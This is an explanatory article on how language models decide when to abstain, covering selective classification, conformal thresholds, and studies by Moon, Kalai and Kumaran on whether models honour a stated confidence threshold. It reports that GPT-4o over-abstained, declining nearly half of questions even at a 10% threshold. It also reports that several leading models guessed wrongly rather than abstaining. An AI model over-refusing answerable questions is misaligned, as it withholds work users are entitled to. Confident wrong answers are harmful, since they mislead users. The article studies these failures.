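The version of *Predictable Compression Failures* (2026) at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has the narrower subtitle "Order Sensitivity and Information Budgeting for Evidence-Grounded Binary Adjudication". According to the conference's summary, the method is for decisions that someone can check, such as yes-or-no questions and pass-or-fail tests, and doesn't aim to solve all hallucination in open-ended writing. The later version also reports that order effects on the probabilities were much smaller in larger models. Order effects can't be measured when a model answers from its weights alone, as it might when asked for someone's birthday, because there are no passages to shuffle.

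### Thresholds from held-out questions

Developers can also find a threshold by testing the model on questions with known answers. This requires neither a theory of memory nor calibrated confidence. In *selective classification*, which Ran El-Yaniv and colleagues developed from 2010, a system ranks answers by a confidence score and withholds those below a cutoff. With enough held-out questions, a developer can choose the cutoff so that, with 95% probability for example, the error rate among answered questions stays below a chosen level.

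*Conformal methods* offer a related guarantee. Suppose a developer has 999 held-out questions and wants the model to give wrong answers on at most 5% of all questions. The developer lowers the cutoff as far as possible while the model still gives no more than 49 wrong answers on the held-out set. Counting the next question as a possible error brings the total to at most 50 out of 1,000. If that question comes from the same source as the others, it was equally likely to have been any of the 1,000, so the chance that the model answers it wrongly is at most 5%.

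This guarantee holds on average, not for each question. It also limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not of the answers given. A model that answers only 100 of 1,000 questions could get 50 of those wrong and still meet the 5% limit.

Both guarantees fail when the new questions come from a different population. If a developer tests a cutoff on equal numbers of facts and false claims, the results are weak evidence of how it will perform when only one in a hundred of the claims users ask about is true.

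Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, shows a similar failure in real models. The study tested four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training after pretraining. Each model answered a question and then, in a fresh chat, judged whether its answer was correct. Moon used questions with known answers to convert these judgements into estimated chances of being right. A program then withheld every answer whose estimated chance was below *t*.

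The method worked fairly well when the questions for this conversion came from the same mix as the test questions. At a threshold of 50%, the models answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. At 75%, they answered 17% and got 82% of those right, and at 90%, they answered 4% and got 89% of those right. The gain over abstaining on everything was small at the two higher thresholds, because these small models were seldom reliable enough to meet them. When the models had to answer every question, they got 35% to 61% right.

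Moon then set the conversion on one collection, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA. At a threshold of 75%, the models answered 29% of questions and scored less than if they had abstained on all of them, so fewer than 75% of their answers were right. When the conversion was set on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the cutoff was too cautious, but the models did not score below full abstention. PopQA includes many obscure subjects, and models recall rarer facts less well, so the same self-assessment may indicate a lower chance of being right there. Moon's method has no formal guarantee, but a conformal threshold would face the same change of population.

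The method also needs enough labelled questions. With OLMo 3 7B and a threshold of 75%, a cutoff based on 100 questions did worse than abstaining on everything, while one based on 200 did better.

### Do models follow a threshold when told one?

Stating the threshold *t* in the question helps only if the model acts on it. Kalai and colleagues found that the four leading models they tested generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question. Their accuracy on the questions they answered was below the stated threshold.

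GPT-4o, a model from 2024, erred in the opposite direction. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave it 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four possible answers each. The prompt told the model to silently judge its chance of being right, answer if that chance was above a given threshold, and otherwise choose a fifth option that asked for help.

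The model abstained more as the threshold rose, and it abstained less on questions where its confidence had been high in an earlier test. A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold passed its confidence. For GPT-4o, the fitted switching point, in percent, was roughly

threshold = 1.8 × confidence − 98.

According to the formula, when the model was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. Even at full confidence, it would abstain half the time at a threshold of 82%. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was just 10%.

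Abstaining too often can also lower a model's score. In another part of the experiment, GPT-4o's prompt had no threshold but included the advice that it was better to be safe than sorry. Without the option to abstain, the model had got 63.7% right and 36.3% wrong. With the option, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong. Under Chow's scoring, abstaining this often scores higher than always answering only if a wrong answer loses more than about 1.5 points.

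Kumaran and colleagues also showed that confidence helps cause the decision to abstain. They found a direction in the activations of Gemma 3 27B that separated high from low confidence, and added or subtracted it while the model ran. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered confidence and 7.0% when they raised it. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with lowered confidence and 53.7% with raised confidence. The additional answers were right about half the time, so the confidence that affected abstention was only loosely related to whether an answer was right.

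How often Gemma abstained depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. With GPT-4o's prompt, it hardly abstained until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 rewordings and used the one with the highest abstention rate at a threshold of 100%, so Gemma's response to the threshold looks better than an ordinary user could expect.

#### Naming the option matters more than the number

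Moon separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of the wording. One version of the prompt contained only Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule. The other added a line telling the model to reply with just its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows the percentage of 500 questions on which the models abstained:

| Model | Rule only, *t* = 50% | Rule only, *t* = 90% | With "I abstain" line, *t* = 50% | With "I abstain" line, *t* = 90% |
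|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 main versions | 24 | 19 | 93 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80 | 68 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8 | 3 | 82 | 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 19 | 63 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 | 14 | 38 | 41 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40 | 37 | 97 | 98 |

The added line greatly increased abstention, while the threshold made almost no difference. With the rule alone, the average model abstained slightly less at the stricter threshold. Some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one, which is inconsistent if their beliefs stay the same. In one version, this reversal occurred on 40% of the questions.

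Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain these results. In a separate test, Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (applying it as a strict rule), the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46 and Phi-4 reached 0.31, but neither changed its abstentions much when it had to judge its own answers.

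Training helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, which is more lenient and wasn't used in training. A version trained on four thresholds did answer less as the threshold rose. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt eliminated nearly all of both versions' abstentions at a threshold of 75%. The two-threshold training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored above zero at the untrained threshold of 75%.

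Model size may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Moon's main models had at most 8 billion parameters, while the open models that Kumaran and colleagues used had 27 to 671 billion. The format may also matter, because choosing a numbered option after being explicitly told to assess one's confidence is easier than writing a free answer. In both studies, the abstention rate alone would have been misleading, since GPT-4o abstained too often and small open models abstained mainly because of the wording.

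An external program that withholds answers, like the one Moon used, avoids this problem because raising its threshold never increases the number of answers. It still needs labelled questions from the right population.

### How often do leading models abstain?

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis, gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. It also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. The blog Live in the Future lists this rate as 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. None of these is its developer's newest model.

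The rate leaves out the questions a model got right, so it reflects the model's tendency to guess more than how much it has stored. When GPT-5.5 didn't produce the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so about a third of the time.

The blog gives GPT-5.5's accuracy as 57%. The model answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained or gave partial answers on the other 6%. The blog divides 86 by 57 and reports 1.51 wrong answers for each right one, but the 86% is a share of the questions the model didn't get right, while the 57% is a share of all questions. The correct ratio is 37 to 57, or about 0.65.

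On these figures, about 61% of GPT-5.5's full answers were right. That gives it a positive score when the scoring deducts 1 point for each error. If the scoring deducted 3 points and the model answered the same questions, its score would be well below zero.
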